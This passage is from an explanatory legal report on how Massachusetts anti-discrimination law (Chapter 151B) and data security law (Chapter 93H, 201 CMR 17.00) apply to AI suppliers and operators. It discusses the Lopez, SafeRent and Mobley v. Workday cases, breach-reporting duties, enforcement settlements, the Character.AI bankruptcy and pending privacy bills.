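Section 4(5) forbids aiding and abetting. The court dismissed this claim against the division because aiding and abetting requires a violation by someone else, and the officers had not identified a particular city that had itself discriminated.

One justice, Robert Cordy, dissented on the interference claim. He argued that interference should require an intent to discriminate, because "interfere" follows "coerce", "intimidate" and "threaten", which all describe purposeful acts. Duffly agreed that interference must be intentional in some sense, but she considered it enough that the division knowingly kept using a harmful exam.

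The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Lopez v. Massachusetts Division of Human Resources* records that the officers later won in state court, where a judge found after a trial in 2022 that the division had unlawfully interfered with their rights. The state settled for $40 million in 2023 and agreed to create a new exam. But officers lost a parallel federal case against the cities and other employers because the court found the exam job-related. Judges can disagree about whether the same test is valid, and a supplier can be liable under state law even when employers that used its test win under federal law.

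Interference claims do not always succeed. In a later Commonwealth of Massachusetts decision, the state's anti-discrimination commission overturned a hearing officer's finding of liability for interference.

### What the two cases mean for AI suppliers

| Part of section 4 | Who can violate it | What a plaintiff needs | Result for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(1), employment discrimination | Employers | An employment relationship, or possibly control over access to jobs | Dismissed in *Lopez* |
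| 4(4A), interference | Any person | Knowledge that the criteria are not job-related and have a disparate impact | Went ahead in *Lopez* |
| 4(5), aiding and abetting | Any person | A violation by someone else and, under *Lopez*, a shared intent to discriminate | Dismissed in *Lopez*, went ahead in *SafeRent* |

The *SafeRent* ruling has a weakness because Kelley allowed the aiding claims to proceed without discussing the requirement of shared intent. In *Lopez*, the court said that someone who aids discrimination must share "an intent to discriminate not unlike that of the alleged principal offender". That is hard to prove when a landlord has simply bought a neutral-looking score and neither company meant any harm, so another supplier could ask a court to reach a different result.

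Interference may be a firmer basis for a claim. Suppose a company sells software that ranks résumés. Its own tests show that the software advances 30% of White applicants but only 15% of Black applicants, and that the rankings do not predict job performance. If the company keeps selling the software unchanged, it knows both facts that *Lopez* requires. Section 4(4A) protects "any right" under Chapter 151B, so tenants could probably bring similar claims, although *Lopez* concerned employment and Louis and Douglas did not claim interference.

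The drawback of *Lopez* is that a supplier might avoid liability by never testing its product. In the Earnest case, the Attorney General's office alleged that failing to test a lending model was itself unfair under Chapter 93A. If courts accepted that theory for hiring tools, suppliers would benefit much less from not testing. Until then, suppliers have a strong reason under *Lopez* to fix problems they find, but careless ones have little reason to test.

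*Mobley v. Workday*, in California, is the leading federal test of a hiring-software supplier's liability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, alleges that Workday's screening tools led to his rejection from more than 100 jobs. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but let his disparate-impact claims continue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of employers that had delegated candidate screening to it. Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That does not fully answer a disparate-impact claim, because software can disadvantage a group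 without identifying its members. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed class certification and asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age-discrimination claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate. It has scheduled a class-action hearing for March 2027, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

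The Massachusetts cases give only indirect guidance on AI hiring. *Lopez* and *SafeRent* began before the advisory, and the Earnest settlement, which came after it, concerned loans. An applicant in Massachusetts could claim interference against the supplier and so avoid the dispute in *Mobley* over whether a supplier is an employer's agent, but would then have to prove what the supplier knew.

### How secure state disparate-impact law is

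The federal government supported Louis and Douglas in 2023. A similar plaintiff could not count on that support now, because President Trump has ordered agencies to move away from disparate-impact liability and the CFPB has removed it from Regulation B. State law has therefore become more important.

On September 17, 2026, Campbell and the attorneys general of 13 other states responded with joint guidance. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* affirms that their states' civil rights laws still forbid unjustified disparate impacts. They argue that neither the president nor federal agencies can change state law through executive orders, rules or memoranda.

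The guidance creates no new rights, and the officials who issued it have an interest in defending their own powers. But their argument is sound as it applies to Chapter 151B. A change in federal policy does not undo the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's decisions on that statute. The court has final authority over the statute's meaning, and it recognized disparate impact under section 4 as early as 1979.

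Federal law could still influence Massachusetts judges. Duffly relied on federal employment cases in *Lopez*, and Kelley wrote that the state and federal housing claims before her "rise or fall together" because they follow the same framework. If the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the Fair Housing Act, landlords and suppliers would ask Massachusetts courts to narrow Chapter 151B in the same way, though the courts could refuse.

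Mortgage bankers have sued over New Jersey's disparate-impact rule. If a court found only that New Jersey's regulators had exceeded their powers, the ruling would matter little in Massachusetts, where disparate-impact liability comes from a statute and the decisions of the state's highest court. A ruling that the U.S. Constitution or a federal statute forbids states from imposing such liability would be more serious, because federal law overrides conflicting state law and companies could use the same argument against Chapter 151B.

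The Trump administration has also opposed state laws on AI, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Chapter 151B is a difficult target because it does not single out AI. Its ban on discrimination applied to the paper exam in *Lopez* and to the algorithm in *SafeRent*. An executive order cannot repeal it. Congress could limit how states apply it to AI, but only if it blocked the use of general laws against AI systems as well as laws written specifically for AI.

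## Personal data: what the security law requires of AI systems

Like Chapter 151B, the Massachusetts Data Security Law (Chapter 93H) is a general law. It does not mention AI, and companies have had to comply with its main regulation since March 2010.

### Who must protect what

The Massachusetts Office of Consumer Affairs and Business Regulation's *201 CMR 17.00* applies to anyone who "owns or licenses" personal information about a Massachusetts resident. It defines that phrase to include anyone who "receives, stores, maintains, processes, or otherwise has access to" the information while providing goods or services or employing people. A company that only runs an AI model on another business's records therefore has to comply. The regulation exempts state agencies and municipalities by excluding them from its definition of "person".

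The definition of personal information is much narrower. It covers a resident's first name or initial and last name only in combination with a Social Security number, a driver's license or state identification number, a financial account number, or a credit or debit card number that would permit access to the resident's account. It excludes information that a company lawfully obtained from public sources.

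The security law applies to a record because of what it contains, regardless of why the company has it. If a user types their full name and Social Security number into a general-purpose chatbot while asking for help with a tax form, the saved conversation contains personal information, even if the operator never asked for the number. An operator with many Massachusetts users should assume that it holds such records.

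### The written security program

Section 17.03 requires a written information security program, and section 17.04 lists what the program must include for computer systems. The table shows how the main requirements could apply to AI. Its right-hand column is an interpretation, since the regulation gives no AI examples.

| Requirement | Possible application to an AI system |
|---|---|
| Put at least one employee in charge of the program | That person's job includes the data in AI tools |
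| Assess foreseeable risks and improve weak safeguards | Check whether a model could reveal one customer's data to another |
| Choose capable service providers and require security by contract | Vet the outside company that hosts a model |
| Limit access to people who need the data for their jobs | Stop most engineers from reading logs of users' requests |
| Encrypt personal information sent over public networks or wirelessly, or stored on portable devices | Encrypt requests sent to a hosted model over the internet |
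| Monitor systems for unauthorized use or access | Look for unusual downloads of logs or training files |
| Keep firewalls, security patches and malware protection reasonably up to date | Maintain the servers that run the model and store its records |
| Review security every year and after material changes in business practices | Review it when the company adopts an AI tool that handles personal information |

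The program must also cover staff training, discipline for people who break the rules, and former employees' access.

How much a company must do depends on its size, its resources, how much data it stores and how confidential the data is. The computer security rules apply only "to the extent technically feasible", and several of them require "reasonable" measures. A leak therefore does not prove that a company broke the regulation. But a large AI company would find it hard to excuse weak security by pointing to the cost.

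The regulation has two gaps that matter for AI. It does not require companies to encrypt data on ordinary servers, where most logs are stored, and it does not limit how long they may keep personal information.

### Who must report a breach

Section 3 of Chapter 93H, the Massachusetts General Court's *Duty to report known security breach or unauthorized use of personal information*, requires a company that owns or licenses the data to notify the Attorney General, the state's consumer affairs office and the affected residents. A company that only stores the data for someone else must notify the owner or licensor and cooperate with it.

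Either duty can arise from a "breach of security", which involves a substantial risk of identity theft or fraud and either unencrypted data or encrypted data along with the key. It can also arise when an unauthorized person acquires or uses a resident's personal information, or when someone uses it "for an unauthorized purpose". This second trigger does not mention encryption or a risk of fraud.

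Section 3 requires companies to give notice "as soon as practicable and without unreasonable delay", but sets no fixed number of days. They may not wait until they have counted everyone affected. The notice to the state must cover the incident, the number of residents known to be affected, the type of information and the company's response. The company must also disclose whether it has a written information security program, so a company without one must tell the attorney general, who can sue it.

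Residents get a different letter, which explains how to freeze their credit for free and what other help is available. The law forbids it from describing the nature of the breach, so residents might not learn from it that their data leaked from an AI system. They can file a public records request for the notice that the company sent to the state.

### An invented example: a lender and a hosted model

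Suppose a Massachusetts lender sends loan applications to an outside company's AI model, which summarizes each one for the lender's staff. The applications contain names, Social Security numbers and bank account numbers. The AI company logs every request and keeps the logs for 30 days so that its engineers can investigate faults.

The lender must cover this arrangement in its own security program. Before sending any applications, it must take reasonable steps to check that the AI company can protect them, and it must require appropriate security in the contract. It must also encrypt the applications in transit.

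Although the AI company is a service provider, it cannot rely on the lender's program. Because it receives and stores personal information while providing a service, it also "owns or licenses" that information under the regulation. It therefore needs its own written program, which must cover the logs.

The lender could avoid much of this by removing the Social Security and account numbers before it sends an application. If the AI company then holds only names, incomes and debts, it has no personal information as the regulation defines it. Removing the numbers makes identity theft less likely, but the logs would still contain the applicants' financial details, which 201 CMR 17.00 would no longer protect there.

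#### If the AI company trains on the applications

If the AI company also uses the applications to train a new model, 201 CMR 17.00 requires it to protect the training files like any other record of personal information. The company's risk assessment should consider whether the new model could repeat an applicant's details to a stranger. The regulation does not specifically forbid this use of the applications or require the applicants' consent.

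Deleting the files later might not remove that risk. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that models can retain personal details from their training data and that people can sometimes recover them. The regulation defines a "record" as any material that preserves information, "regardless of physical form", so a model that had memorized Social Security numbers could arguably be one too.

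If the lender's contract allows the AI company to use applications only for summaries, training on them looks like use "for an unauthorized purpose". Read literally, section 3 would then require the AI company to tell the lender, and the lender to notify the state and the applicants, even without a hacker. The AI company could reply that the section is about identity theft and that nobody outside the company saw the data. Section 3 does not specify whose authorization counts, so a lender that wants to prevent this dispute should address training explicitly in the contract.

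#### If the logs leak

Suppose instead that a hacker copies logs containing 4,000 Massachusetts residents' applications. The AI company must tell the lender when the incident happened, what kind of incident it was and how the company is responding, but it does not have to reveal trade secrets. The lender must then notify the Attorney General, the consumer affairs office and the 4,000 applicants.

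This assumes that the AI company "maintains or stores" the applications but does not own or license them. The regulation's definition of "owns or licenses" would make it an owner or licensor, but that definition is for terms "as used in 201 CMR 17.00", and section 3 would make little sense if everyone who stored data also owned it. The AI company has a weaker argument that it only maintains or stores the applications if it has trained on them, because it then holds them for its own purposes as well as the lender's. It would then be safer to ensure that the state and the applicants receive notice, whichever company sends it.

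If the hacker took only encrypted logs, without the key, the incident would not be a breach of security. But the companies would still have to consider the second trigger, because it has no express exception for encrypted data.

The Attorney General could sue either company under Chapter 93A if it had neglected its duties. Applicants might also be able to sue. Chapter 93H does not expressly give them that right, but the law firm DWT cites a 2019 federal decision, *Portier v. NEO Technology Solutions*, to suggest that they may be able to enforce Chapter 93H through Chapter 93A.

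### Two enforcement cases

Two recent settlements give an idea of the standard that an AI company would face, although neither concerned AI.

Peabody Properties manages about 227 residential properties in Massachusetts. Hackers used phishing emails to get into its network, and the company had five data breaches between November 2019 and September 2021. The breaches exposed Social Security, driver's license and bank account information and led to nearly 14,000 notices. Peabody took almost seven months to report the first two. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $795,000 in a consent judgment, a settlement that a court must approve, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Reaches $795,000 Settlement with Property Management Company*, 2025).

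Peabody also agreed to specific security measures that Section 17.04 of the regulation does not name, including multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), an intrusion detection system and an inventory of its equipment. The settlement binds only Peabody, but it suggests what the office now considers adequate under a regulation that companies first had to meet in 2010. If a property manager needs these measures, an AI company with far more records will struggle to argue that they are excessive.

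The other case involved Comstar, which handles billing for ambulance services. In January 2026 it agreed to pay $515,000 to two states over a breach that affected about 326,000 Massachusetts residents. Like the AI company in the example, Comstar holds data about its clients' customers rather than its own, but this did not exempt it from state enforcement.

The payments were not proportional to the number of people affected. Peabody agreed to pay about $57 per notice, while Comstar agreed to pay less than $2 per affected Massachusetts resident. Peabody's repeated breaches and late notices may explain some of the difference, but two settlements are too few to establish a formula. A small breach could still be expensive for an AI company, especially if the company reports it late.

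### What the definition leaves out: Character.AI

Most of what people tell a chatbot is not personal information under Chapter 93H. A conversation about depression is outside the definition even if the user's full name is attached, unless it also includes one of the numbers the definition lists. Most browsing and location records are also outside the definition, as are a model's inferences, such as a guess that a user is pregnant.

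The bankruptcy of Character Technologies shows how much this leaves out. The company runs Character.AI, where people chat with AI characters, some of which present themselves as therapists or doctors. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 and planned to sell its assets. Two days later, Campbell joined a coalition of attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia in filing a notice with the bankruptcy court, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

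According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the company holds chats, audio calls, behavioral data, device identifiers and subscribers' payment details. Chapter 93H would cover the payment details if they include names and full card numbers. It would not cover most of the chats, even though the states thought they were so revealing that removing names might not make them anonymous.

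The states filed a notice rather than a lawsuit or an objection. *Explaining notice of interest* (Rijo, 2026) describes this kind of filing as a way to warn the court and potential buyers about issues while keeping the right to object later. The states listed nine measures they wanted any buyer to adopt, including not training models on chats beyond what users had validly agreed to and letting all users delete their data before a sale. 201 CMR 17.00 does not require either of these two measures.

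Rijo reported that the states might ask for a consumer privacy ombudsman under sections 332 and 363(b)(1) of the federal Bankruptcy Code. The states also said that their investigations had found possible violations of state law, which *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office, described as "potential consumer protection and privacy violations". Unlike many states, Massachusetts has no general privacy law to cite. For most of the chats, Campbell's most likely state-law claim would be under Chapter 93A, which would require her to show that the company had treated users unfairly or deceived them.

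The bankruptcy provisions are also limited. They require an ombudsman only when a company's privacy policy bars it from transferring personal data, and Bot Mutiny reported that Character.AI's policy did not. The court still ordered that an ombudsman be appointed after the states pressed for one. On November 20, a coalition of states asked the judge to exclude sensitive data, and models trained on it, from the sale. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* does not include Massachusetts among the states opposing the data sale.

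On December 2 the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the chatbot platform, at more than $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the transfer will exclude accounts of users under 18 but include adults' chat histories. The states believe that the company misclassified many minors as adults, so the exclusion may miss some children. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

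### The broader privacy bills

Massachusetts lawmakers have been working on a law that would cover much more data. The Senate passed its version on September 25, 2025, and the House passed its own on June 5, 2026, by a vote of 146 to 0.

The House bill would require companies to get a person's affirmative consent before selling or sharing sensitive information, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). The bill would also ban the sale of precise location data and add protections for minors. MediaPost's *Massachusetts House Passes Sweeping Privacy Bill* (2026) reported that residents could also opt out of targeted advertising. These rules would limit what a company may do with data even if it keeps the data secure. If the final definition of sensitive information includes what people reveal about their mental health, a chatbot company would need permission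 to sell those conversations.

A major dispute is over who could enforce the law. The House bill gives that power to the Attorney General and, in some cases, to private individuals. Suresh (2026), in *To maximize consumer protection, new data privacy law must include*, argues that the law will protect residents only if they have the right to sue. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Lawmakers should finish what they started* adds that Chapter 93A already allows private suits and the new law should too. Businesses often oppose private suits because a class action over a technical mistake can cost them far more than the harm it caused. But without private suits, enforcement would depend on how many cases the Attorney General's office had the staff and the will to bring.

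The two chambers still had to agree on a single text, and Action Network's *Get These Bills Over the Finish Line* urged them to do so before formal sessions ended on July 31, 2026. Suresh was still writing about a future law in mid-October, and no final law had been reported by early December. Lawmakers would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed by the end of the current legislature's term in early January 2027.
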